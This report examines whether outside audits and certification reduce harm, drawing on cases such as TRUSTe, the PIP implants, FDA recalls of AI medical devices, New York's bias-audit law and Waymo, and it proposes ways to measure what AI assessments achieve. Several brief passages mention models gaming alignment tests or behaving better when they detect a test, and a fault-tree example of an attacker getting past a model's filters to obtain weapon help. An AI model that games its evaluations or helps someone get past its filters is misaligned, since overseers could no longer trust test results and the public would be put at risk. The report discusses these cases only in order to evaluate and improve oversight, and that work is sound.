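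The US Federal Trade Commission (2015) approved a settlement over its complaint that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013.

### Why a certificate can look better than it is

A certificate can also seem more effective than it is because of which organisations choose to get it. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that sets out basic protections against hacking, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. Private bodies issue the certificates after checking an organisation's answers to a questionnaire and, at the higher level, also testing its systems. The government's best-known figure for the scheme is that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims.

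The scheme could plausibly prevent many attacks, since criminals often rely on exactly the weaknesses it covers. But the figure compares organisations that have the protections with others that don't, and these probably differ in many ways. Suppose careful companies make 2 claims per 100 companies a year and careless ones make 20. Suppose also that the certificate reduces claims by a fifth, and that all the careful companies get it and none of the careless ones do (all illustrative). Certified companies then make 1.6 claims per 100:

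1 − 1.6 / 20 = 0.92

In this hypothetical case, the certificate would appear to prevent 92% of claims but would actually prevent only 20%. Real companies never divide so neatly into careful ones that get certified and careless ones that don't, so the true effect could well be larger than 20%. An insurer can use the 92% figure whether or not the certificate causes the difference, because it only needs to know which customers will claim less. A government deciding whether to make the certificate compulsory needs to know how many claims the certificate itself prevents, because careless companies would not become careful by passing a questionnaire.

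### The frauds that auditors do not find

Most large companies must have a private firm audit their accounts every year. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 1,921 cases in which employees or managers defrauded their own organisations. External auditors were the first to detect 3% of these cases, while tips, mostly from employees, uncovered 43%.

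External audits were the first to uncover 3% of the frauds in the survey. This doesn't show that audits are nearly useless, because the survey includes only frauds that somebody discovered, and each is credited to whoever noticed it first. A colleague can report a false invoice the same afternoon, while the auditor comes once a year and looks mainly for errors large enough to distort the accounts, which many thefts are far too small to do.

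The survey can't measure deterrence, since a fraud that nobody attempts never becomes a case. Suppose employees would commit 1,000 frauds without audits, and the prospect of an audit deters 300 of them (illustrative figures). If the other 700 are all eventually discovered and auditors are the first to discover 21, the auditors' share is 3%, even though audits prevented 30% of the frauds. If audits deterred no fraud and auditors were the first to discover 30 of the 1,000, their share would also be 3%. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how much fraud there would be without audits.

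The figure suggests that an annual visit is a poor substitute for hearing from employees who are willing to speak up. This is relevant to AI companies that let assessors talk only to approved staff.

### Breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. The implants carried the European mark of conformity, based on a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a private German firm. TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body, meaning that a European government had authorised it to assess products such as medical devices.

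In a 2017 judgment on the case, the EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It had never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. The assessment covered too little, because TÜV Rheinland assessed how PIP said it made implants and nobody compared that with what PIP bought and put into them. The court held that European law did not then require unannounced visits or product tests unless there were signs of a problem, so the certifier could follow the rules and still miss the fraud. European rules now require unannounced audits.

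The Boeing 737 MAX was a failure of government approval, although people outside government did much of the work. Stein and colleagues describe American public bodies as heavily involved at every step of aviation audits, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates many of the checks to the manufacturer's own employees. The FAA authorises these employees to act on its behalf, but they are not third parties.

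The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly, and the two crashes killed 346 people. During development, Boeing had given the software much more control over the tail than in the original design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found in 2019 that the FAA had received information about the software in fragments, so its officials did not understand what the changes meant. The FAA therefore approved the plane based partly on outdated information about its design.

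### Which findings carry over to AI

The workplace studies measure the combined effect of every step, from what the inspector finds to how long the repair lasts. Their results can therefore be compared with the illustrative 15% in the bank example, which would save the bank about $76,000 a year.

| Who assesses | Measured reduction | Same reduction for the bank (dollars a year) |
|---|---|---|
| California's government inspectors | 9.4% of injuries | 47,000 |
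| Federal government inspectors | 4% to 9% of serious injuries | 20,000–45,000 |
| Private certifiers of safety management | 20% of injuries and illnesses | 100,000 |

The 15% falls inside this range by coincidence and does not confirm the range. The percentages probably don't carry over to AI. Factory inspectors work from settled rules about known hazards, and a missing guard on a saw is easy to recognise. AI assessors still disagree about what to test for and whether the tests measure it. Factories also change much more slowly than frontier models, which helps explain how one inspection could prevent injuries for five years.

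Government inspectors also have powers that most AI assessors lack. An assessor who can only recommend a repair is more like a private certifier, and the evidence for private certification is less reliable than the evidence for government inspection. The 20% figure for safety management is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001 because it suggests that certifying procedures can be associated with fewer injuries. But it comes from companies that volunteered, in a field where people already knew which procedures prevent injuries.

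For ordinary, frequent harms, the methods of these studies apply to AI better than their numbers do. The bank can count account takeovers much as California counted injuries. Catastrophes are harder to study this way. The federal researchers needed thousands of dangerous workplaces to detect a reduction of a few per cent, and even then the result was borderline. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and none has caused the kind of disaster their risk reports are about. A fall in workplace injuries is very weak evidence about whether an assessor would prevent such a disaster.

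A developer that agrees to outside assessment may search its logs more thoroughly and report more incidents, as Anthropic did when it prepared material for METR. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would then penalise those that search most thoroughly. Workers' compensation claims avoided this problem in California because inspections did not change anyone's reason to file one. The bank's refunds to defrauded customers might serve the same purpose, but frontier developers have no obvious equivalent for most of their internal incidents.

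Adverse selection is a danger for AI certificates too, especially if developers can choose among private certifiers and the cheapest one relies on the developers' own answers. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body might have noticed years earlier that TRUSTe was skipping rechecks. It would have helped less with PIP unless its standards had required auditors to inspect the silicone.

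## What has happened to AI products after they were approved or audited?

Some AI medical devices, hiring tools and driverless cars have been in use for years since outsiders reviewed them, and researchers have useful records of what went wrong afterwards. A government agency reviewed the devices, while private auditors examined the hiring tools and parts of one car company's safety work. None of these records involves a frontier model.

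### Medical devices after clearance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a product off the market. It clears nearly all AI medical devices through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company does not have to run a trial on patients first.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. A recall can mean correcting a device on site rather than removing it. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

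Many of the problems appeared early. Of the 182 recalls, 79 came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. The rate of first recalls therefore fell from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% a year over the next two and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Littlewood and Strigini described the same pattern in other software. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances should lapse unless the company supplies confirming data, which would make use of this early period.

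Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. Companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways, so a study might not have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which Lee and colleagues think may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. These companies may also sell more units, which would give more people the chance to notice a fault. A device may therefore have avoided a recall because few people use it rather than because it is sound.

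A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern but a less certain link between recalls and clinical evidence. They counted 43 recalled devices among 903. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The data end in August 2024, slightly earlier than those of Lee and colleagues.

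Most of that threefold difference disappears once the analysis accounts for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware, Ren and colleagues estimate a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study (range 1.6% to 16.8%) and a 3.7% chance with one (range 1.2% to 12.7%). The two ranges overlap almost completely. Hardware seems to matter more. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software and hardware but only 2.1% of those that were software alone, so some of these recalls may have had little to do with the AI.

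The FDA also lets accredited private organisations review some lower-risk devices, and their record would be a better guide to what private AI assessors can achieve. Ren and colleagues report recalls for 5.5% of the devices eligible for private review and 4.1% of the others. After adjustment, eligible devices appeared less likely to be recalled than the others, but the estimate is very uncertain. These results don't measure how well private reviewers do, because companies with eligible devices can still go straight to the FDA, and the study did not record who reviewed each device.

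### What a bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Dividing a group's rate by the rate of the most selected group gives its impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

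impact ratio for women = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, so "passing" means little more than having had the audit.

Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. The true figures could be better or worse, because 83% of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants.

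Suppose 50 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, since the missing applicants would all have to belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

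An audit can also use data from other employers, so it may include few or none of the decisions made by the company that publishes it. When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data instead. In some cases the test data consisted of randomly generated scores, which can't be used to measure how the tool treats applicants.

For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group above the median score, but an employer may interview only the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. If the employer then interviews the top 100, and 80 of them are men, women have a quarter of the men's chance of an interview.

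The law doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy. A tool that rejected everyone over 55 could have excellent ratios for race and sex. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, often Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. The ratios also don't show whether the tool is good at choosing people for the job.

### Who published an audit, and who checked

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers largely decide whether their own tools qualify.

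Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. According to researchers quoted in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, lawyers may consider breaking this law less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. Published audits are therefore likely to make hiring tools look fairer than they are, whereas adverse selection made TRUSTe's members less trustworthy than other websites.

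The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In September 2024 it said it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One likely reason is that rejected applicants rarely know that a tool screened them.

Another is that complaints got lost. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of a review by the New York State Comptroller, reports that 75% of test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the department. The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. If all 17 were real, the department caught about 6% of them, a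 tenth of the detection rate assumed for the bank's assessor. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

None of these reviews measures whether hiring has become fairer. It may have, since an employer could have dropped a biased tool to avoid publishing an audit of it. The published audits would not show this benefit of the law.

### Waymo's audits and its recalls

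Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It has announced three outside reviews, all by TÜV SÜD, a German certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland, which was involved in the breast implant case.

The first audit covered Waymo's programme for working with police, fire and medical crews. According to Waymo (2024), it included tests on a closed course of whether the cars recognise officers' instructions. Waymo (2025) announced two more audits. One covered how Waymo prepares and manages its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough to drive without a human. The other covered remote assistance, in which staff answer questions the cars send when a situation is unclear. TÜV SÜD read policies, interviewed employees and spent several days watching the remote assistance operation. It concluded that the programmes followed industry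 best practice, which a Waymo manager says Waymo spent years helping to shape. In the 2025 audits TÜV SÜD checked procedures but did not measure how often the cars crash.

| What TÜV SÜD reviewed | When Waymo announced it | Related problem that came up later |
|---|---|---|
| Work with emergency crews, including response to officers' instructions | December 2024 | Cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals (recall, November 2026) |
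| Remote assistance | November 2025 | A remote worker wrongly told a car that it could ignore a school bus (January 2026) |
| Management of the safety case | November 2025 | Cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a recall meant to prevent this (October and November 2026) |

These pairings look worse in hindsight than they are. An operation can follow best practice and still occasionally give a wrong answer, and TÜV SÜD never said otherwise. But a passenger who read that independent experts had confirmed the cars' response to police officers could easily have taken that as a broader promise.

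The school bus problem took a long time to fix. Texas officials said that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times in the first months of the 2025 school year (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). Waymo updated its software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. By then, Austin's school district had counted five more incidents after the updates, and Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day (Shepardson, 2026).

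The National Transportation Safety Board describes a January case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children in Austin and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

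*NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, began to examine whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the new software was fully in place. The period after the fix was also much longer, so the higher count doesn't by itself show that the fix failed. As a hypothetical example, if the cars had passed five buses a month for three months before the fix and two a month for nine school months after it, there would be 15 incidents before and 18 after, even though the fix had cut the monthly rate by 60%. To judge the repair, the regulator needs the number of incidents per mile driven near school buses.

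The evidence against the first repair is stronger on freeways. Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026 after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Eleven more incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision. California then barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets, and its second recall, which covered 4,488 cars, keeps them off freeways until the company has a better solution. The restriction removes the danger while it lasts but makes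 the service less useful.

### How safe the cars are, and how much of that is due to the audits

Waymo's cars crash far less than human drivers. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact, so they are a little too narrow.

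| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and published the list of crashes so others can repeat it. The figures for human drivers are less certain. Many drivers never report minor crashes, so Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. It made no such correction for serious injuries. It relied on police reports for its own serious crashes and classed a crash as "unknown" if it could not get the report in time. Waymo counted only three serious crashes, so one or two more would noticeably change the percentage, though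 the reduction would still be very large.

Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, 88 of the 183, were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. These were down only 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in some of these, a human driver probably hit the Waymo car from behind.

The comparison leaves out some of the behaviour that led to the recalls. Its human benchmark excludes freeways, and the comparison does not count a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. It does count collisions like one in Santa Monica, where, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal because it occasionally kills a child, and three serious crashes are far too few to show how often that would happen.

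Waymo's cars can also all fail in the same way at once, because they run much the same software. In December 2025 they froze and blocked traffic during a large power failure in San Francisco, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they don't all make the same one at the same time. We can learn little about the chance of a fleet-wide failure from an average over 271 million miles.

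The reduction in crashes reflects the whole product, including its sensors, software, maintenance and choice of routes. The audits contributed the difference between Waymo's record and the record it would have had without TÜV SÜD. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes, Waymo had 18, and Waymo would have had 19 without the audits. Waymo would then have had 82% fewer crashes than human drivers, and the audits would have reduced Waymo's crashes by about 5%. That effect would be too small to detect, since the range in the table corresponds to 15 to 21 crashes.

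The audits may have contributed more than that, or nothing. Waymo had been running its taxi service for years before the first audit, and a company that volunteers for three audits was probably careful already. The school district reported the school bus problem, which the auditors had not found, with video from cameras on its buses. Similarly, tips from employees uncover more fraud than external auditors do.

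### What was left after the reviews

Much of the remaining risk came from unfinished or failed repairs. Device makers had not resolved 59% of their recalls when the study ended, and Waymo had to recall its cars twice for entering closed freeway lanes. The bank example assumed that a typical fix stops 80% of the losses from a flaw, which looks optimistic for problems like these. But successful repairs don't lead to second recalls or headlines, so the public record probably makes repairs look less effective than they are.

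The remaining risk is harder to compare. About 8% of cleared AI devices were recalled within five years, and Waymo's cars were in about two injury crashes for every three million miles. Hiring tools have no equivalent figure because nobody knows how many employers use them or how many applicants they wrongly reject. A recall is also a poor measure of harm, since it may follow an injury or prevent one.

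Even a perfect count of later failures would not show how much the reviews had helped. The device studies include only products that the FDA authorized. Suppose the agency had rejected another 100 devices, 60 of which would have needed a recall. Those rejections would have halved the number of recalled devices, from 120 to 60. If all 100 had been sound, the rejections would have prevented no recalls. In both cases, the record would show 60 recalled devices among 950. Similarly, outcomes are unknown for New York employers that never published an audit, and there is no unaudited version of Waymo to compare with the audited one. Estimating the effect of a review requires a comparison group, such as similar products that were not reviewed or were reviewed later.

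## How could the reduction be measured for AI?

To measure what an assessment achieves, researchers need two amounts for the same deployments over the same period:

effect of assessment = expected harm with the assessment − expected harm without it

In the bank example, assessment reduces harm from $500,000 to $424,000 a year, a difference of $76,000. We know both amounts only because the example is invented. A real bank uses either the assessed assistant or an unassessed one, so researchers can observe only one amount and have to estimate the other.

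If the developer's staff would have found the forged-confirmation flaw a month later anyway, the assessment prevented only one month of losses. Researchers also have to choose whether to measure harm per conversation or total harm, because a favourable report can increase use, which could raise total harm even if harm per conversation falls.

### Certified against uncertified systems

The easiest comparison is between certified and uncertified systems, but companies choose whether to apply, which can bias the result in either direction. Careful companies may be more likely to volunteer, as with safety management, or less trustworthy companies may want the seal more, as with TRUSTe.

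Reporting distorts the comparison as well. Suppose an unassessed developer has 1,000 incidents a year and notices half of them, so its records show 500. An assessment prevents 200 incidents and also leads the developer to keep better logs, so that it now notices 80% of the remaining 800. Its records show 640. Real incidents have fallen by 20%, while recorded incidents have risen by 28%. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

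Public incident counts have a similar weakness. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts incidents that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tracks through media reports. Such counts rise with journalists' interest as well as harm, and they don't include how often people used the systems.

### Assigning assessments by lottery

Choosing companies for review by lottery prevents the bias that arises when they volunteer. Suppose a developer sells its AI assistant to 400 banks. A regulator could randomly select 200 of them for a thorough review of how they have set it up, give the rest a basic one, and compare the two groups' refunds to defrauded customers per million conversations over the next year.

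Varying the depth of review is easier to defend than leaving some banks unreviewed, but it measures only the effect of the extra depth. If a basic review removes 10% of the risk and a thorough one removes 15%, banks with thorough reviews will have only about 6% less harm than those with basic ones.

A bigger difficulty is that all 400 banks use the same model. If an assessor finds a trick at one bank and the developer fixes the assistant for everyone, every bank benefits and the difference between the groups disappears. A lottery among banks can therefore measure the effect of improvements to the banks' own arrangements, such as payment limits, but not of repairs to the model. To measure those repairs, researchers would have to draw lots among developers, as the Gujarat experiment did among factories, but there are too few frontier developers for that.

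A lottery could still work inside one company. Embedded assessors could list 60 safeguards, pick 30 at random for deep review, and have another team search all 60 for serious flaws a year later, with equal effort on each. The difference between the two halves would measure the review's effect on serious flaws, but not on harm. It would also leave out any benefit from staff taking more care with all 60 because they didn't know which ones would be picked.

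### Audit laws with different start dates

Legislators rarely assign laws by lottery, but they often introduce similar laws at different times. Connecticut will license up to five private bodies to verify AI systems in a pilot that begins on 1 July 2027, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The research received funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the licensing idea, which is a reason to give less weight to its support for the pilot but not to doubt the start date.

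Researchers could compare the change in Connecticut with the change elsewhere. Suppose the state has 60 frauds per million AI conversations before the pilot and 45 after it, while states without such a scheme go from 60 to 50. Connecticut's rate has fallen by 25%, but some of that would have happened anyway. The estimated effect is a 10% reduction, the difference between 45 and the 50 seen elsewhere. This assumes that Connecticut would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other states. Checking that assumption takes several years of earlier data, so somebody has to start collecting it well before July 2027.

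Participation is voluntary, so comparing verified and unverified companies within Connecticut would be misleading if companies that volunteer differ from those that don't. Comparing Connecticut with other states avoids this problem, but the effect will look small if few companies take part. If more companies apply than the five verification bodies can handle, choosing among them by lottery would allow a better comparison than either of these. Lawsuits would be a poor measure of harm, because Connecticut gives verification some weight as evidence in court, which could discourage people from suing even if the systems are no safer. The University of Connecticut has to evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent, so it has good reason to decide early what to compare and how to measure harm.

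Illinois and New York now require frontier developers to get outside audits, but the effects of those laws are much harder to study. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so an audit required by Illinois also changes the model people use in Ohio. Illinois has also begun to require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, so reported incidents may go up just as the audits start.

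The European Union's rules for high-risk AI will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. During the eight months between those dates, systems covered by the rules could be compared with systems not yet covered in the same market. However, the rules require much more than outside assessment, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of all the requirements.

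### Retests and planted flaws

Assessors can compare the version of a system they received with the version the developer repaired, without waiting for anyone to come to harm. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that developers should publish both what a model can do before safety measures and how often it gives dangerous help after them, since a model may seem safe only because it isn't yet very capable.

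Comparing test results from before and after a repair makes the repair look more effective than it is. Some flaws show up unusually often in the first test by chance, and would probably show up less in a second test even without the repair. The developer should therefore keep a copy of the old version and have a fresh team attack both versions in random order, without knowing which is which.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 attempts succeed against the old version of the bank's assistant and 18 of 1,000 against the new one. That is a 40% fall, but the 95% range runs from a 66% fall to a 7% rise. Ten times as many attempts with the same success rates would narrow the range to a fall of between 28% and 50%. The result applies to real use only if the attempts resemble those of real fraudsters and the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test. The comparison also leaves out the effect of any care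 the developer took before the assessor arrived, because both versions benefit from it.

An assessor's detection rate can be measured by planting flaws in AI systems and counting how many the assessor finds. Researchers have done this mostly in one-off experiments, but an oversight body could do it routinely by mixing flawed and clean copies into the systems that assessors already examine. The oversight body should choose the flaws itself, because a developer could plant easy ones to make its assessor look good. An assessor that finds 30 of 50 planted flaws has a detection rate of 60%, with a 95% range of 46% to 72%. Fifty flaws are enough to tell a good assessor from a bad one, but not to rank two decent ones. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on the quality of audits, and planting flaws would be a sensible use of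 that money.

Another way to check assessors is to publish their evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside scientists could then tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game alignment tests. If it has, scores on a retest could improve while the risk stayed the same. With the evidence published, readers can judge how the assessor dealt with such problems. Where companies have redacted the evidence, readers can still look at how well the assessor scored at finding planted flaws.

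### Insurers' records

Insurers have a financial reason to track losses, including those the press never reports. A useful record would include how much each customer uses AI, the date of any certificate, and every claim. Little of this data exists yet. CSIS notes that most answers in a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market reflected "views and opinions rather than data".

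Many AI losses would also be hard to find in insurers' files. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies that were not designed for them, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The estimate comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which both certifies and insures AI agents. If an agent makes a fraudulent transfer and the insurer pays under an ordinary cyber policy, the file may not mention AI.

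To get insurance from AIUC, a company needs a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that involves third-party tests every quarter. Its policyholders include ElevenLabs, whose software powers more than three million voice agents. In Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, a founder of ElevenLabs says the certificate helps companies deploy agents with confidence, and AIUC's chief executive says it addresses the risks that concern businesses. These are sales statements, not loss figures. AIUC has to pay if certified agents cause expensive claims, so it has a stronger reason to be strict than TRUSTe had. But it also gains when more companies want certificates, and a lenient standard might not lead to large claims for years.

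AIUC requires every customer to have its certificate, so even perfect records would give it no uncertified customers to compare against. An insurer that covers both certified and uncertified companies could measure the effect of certification by offering a discount for it to a random half of its customers. Suppose 60% of the companies offered the discount get certified, compared with 20% of the rest, and the group offered the discount makes 4% fewer claims. The offer changed the status of only 40% of that group, so certification reduced claims by about 10% among the companies that the discount persuaded. The insurer has to count every company that received the offer, including those that ignored it, because otherwise differences between companies that choose certification and those that don't will bias the result.

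Researchers should measure the number of claims separately from their cost. CSIS lists AI-related losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's settlement of a copyright case. One loss the size of that settlement would outweigh more than a million the size of Air Canada's. Munich Re, a large German insurer, avoids some of these problems with policies that pay out when an AI system's measured performance drops below an agreed level. The insurer and the customer must therefore agree in advance on how to measure error.

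CSIS also proposes a national database where companies could report AI incidents anonymously. This would help insurers learn what goes wrong. To estimate how often incidents happen, insurers would also need to know how much companies use AI and how many incidents go unreported.

### How many incidents a study needs

The number of incidents limits what any of these comparisons can detect. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the study would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times in five, and would report a difference one time in twenty if there were none. For two groups with equal use, and incidents that happen independently, the approximate requirement is:

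incidents in the unassessed group = 7.85 × (1 + r) / (1 − r)²

Here r is the incident rate in the assessed group divided by the rate in the unassessed group, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. Detecting a 20% fall (r = 0.8) requires about 350 incidents in the unassessed group. The table applies the formula to the bank's illustrative rates of 80 account takeovers and 500 mistaken payments per million conversations.

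| Fall to detect | Incidents in the unassessed group | Conversations per group, counting both kinds | Conversations per group, counting takeovers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 81,000 | 590,000 |
| 20% | 350 | 600,000 | 4.4 million |
| 15% | 650 | 1.1 million | 8.1 million |
| 5% | 6,100 | 10.6 million | 77 million |

A few banks could run such a study in a year. Public records contain much less data. CSIS cites a Stanford count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, which would be barely enough for the unassessed group of one study, even if all the incidents were of the same kind.

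It is sometimes better to count one type of incident than all of them. In the first version of the bank example, the repair cut takeovers from 80 to 50 but did not change the number of mistaken payments. Total incidents fell by 5%, and a study that counted all incidents equally would need more than ten million conversations per group to detect that. Takeovers alone fell by 37.5%, which a study could detect with about 90 takeovers, or 1.1 million conversations per group. Takeovers also account for four fifths of the bank's losses, so they are the better measure in any case.

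Incidents often come in bursts because fraudsters reuse a trick that works. If each trick leads to ten takeovers, 350 takeovers provide only about as much information as 35 independent ones, so a study that needs 350 independent takeovers would have to observe about 3,500.

Catastrophes are too rare for this method to work. Suppose an unassessed frontier developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. With five such developers, 350 catastrophes would take 70,000 years. If five assessed and five unassessed developers all got through the next decade without a catastrophe, that result would be almost as likely if assessment were useless as if it removed nearly all the risk. Researchers could instead count near misses, such as AI agents breaking into outside systems. But assessors might prevent the common kinds of near miss and still overlook the rare failure that leads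 to catastrophe.

### Estimating the risk of disasters

Engineers estimate the risk of rare disasters by breaking them into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard tools for this. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster to the combinations of causes that could produce it, while an event tree follows the possible consequences of one failure. American nuclear regulators published the first large-scale study of this kind in 1975 (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

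Take a small fault tree with illustrative probabilities. An attacker wants help with a weapon, and needs both a model that is able to help, which has a probability of 50%, and a way past its filters. The attacker might trick the public product (2%) or get onto a contractor platform with no filters (5%). Either way in is enough, so if the two are independent:

chance of getting past the filters = 1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.069

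chance of getting help = 0.5 × 0.069 ≈ 0.034

If an assessor finds the unfiltered platform and the developer closes it, the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, a reduction of about 71%. This can be calculated without waiting for an attack. But the tree can include the platform only if somebody knows about it. Anthropic's February risk report left out its contractor platforms, so a tree based on that report would have shown 1% both before and after the platform was closed.

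Jackson and colleagues identify this as the main reason that nuclear methods fit AI poorly. Engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), attackers also adapt to new defences, which quickly makes models based on past data obsolete.

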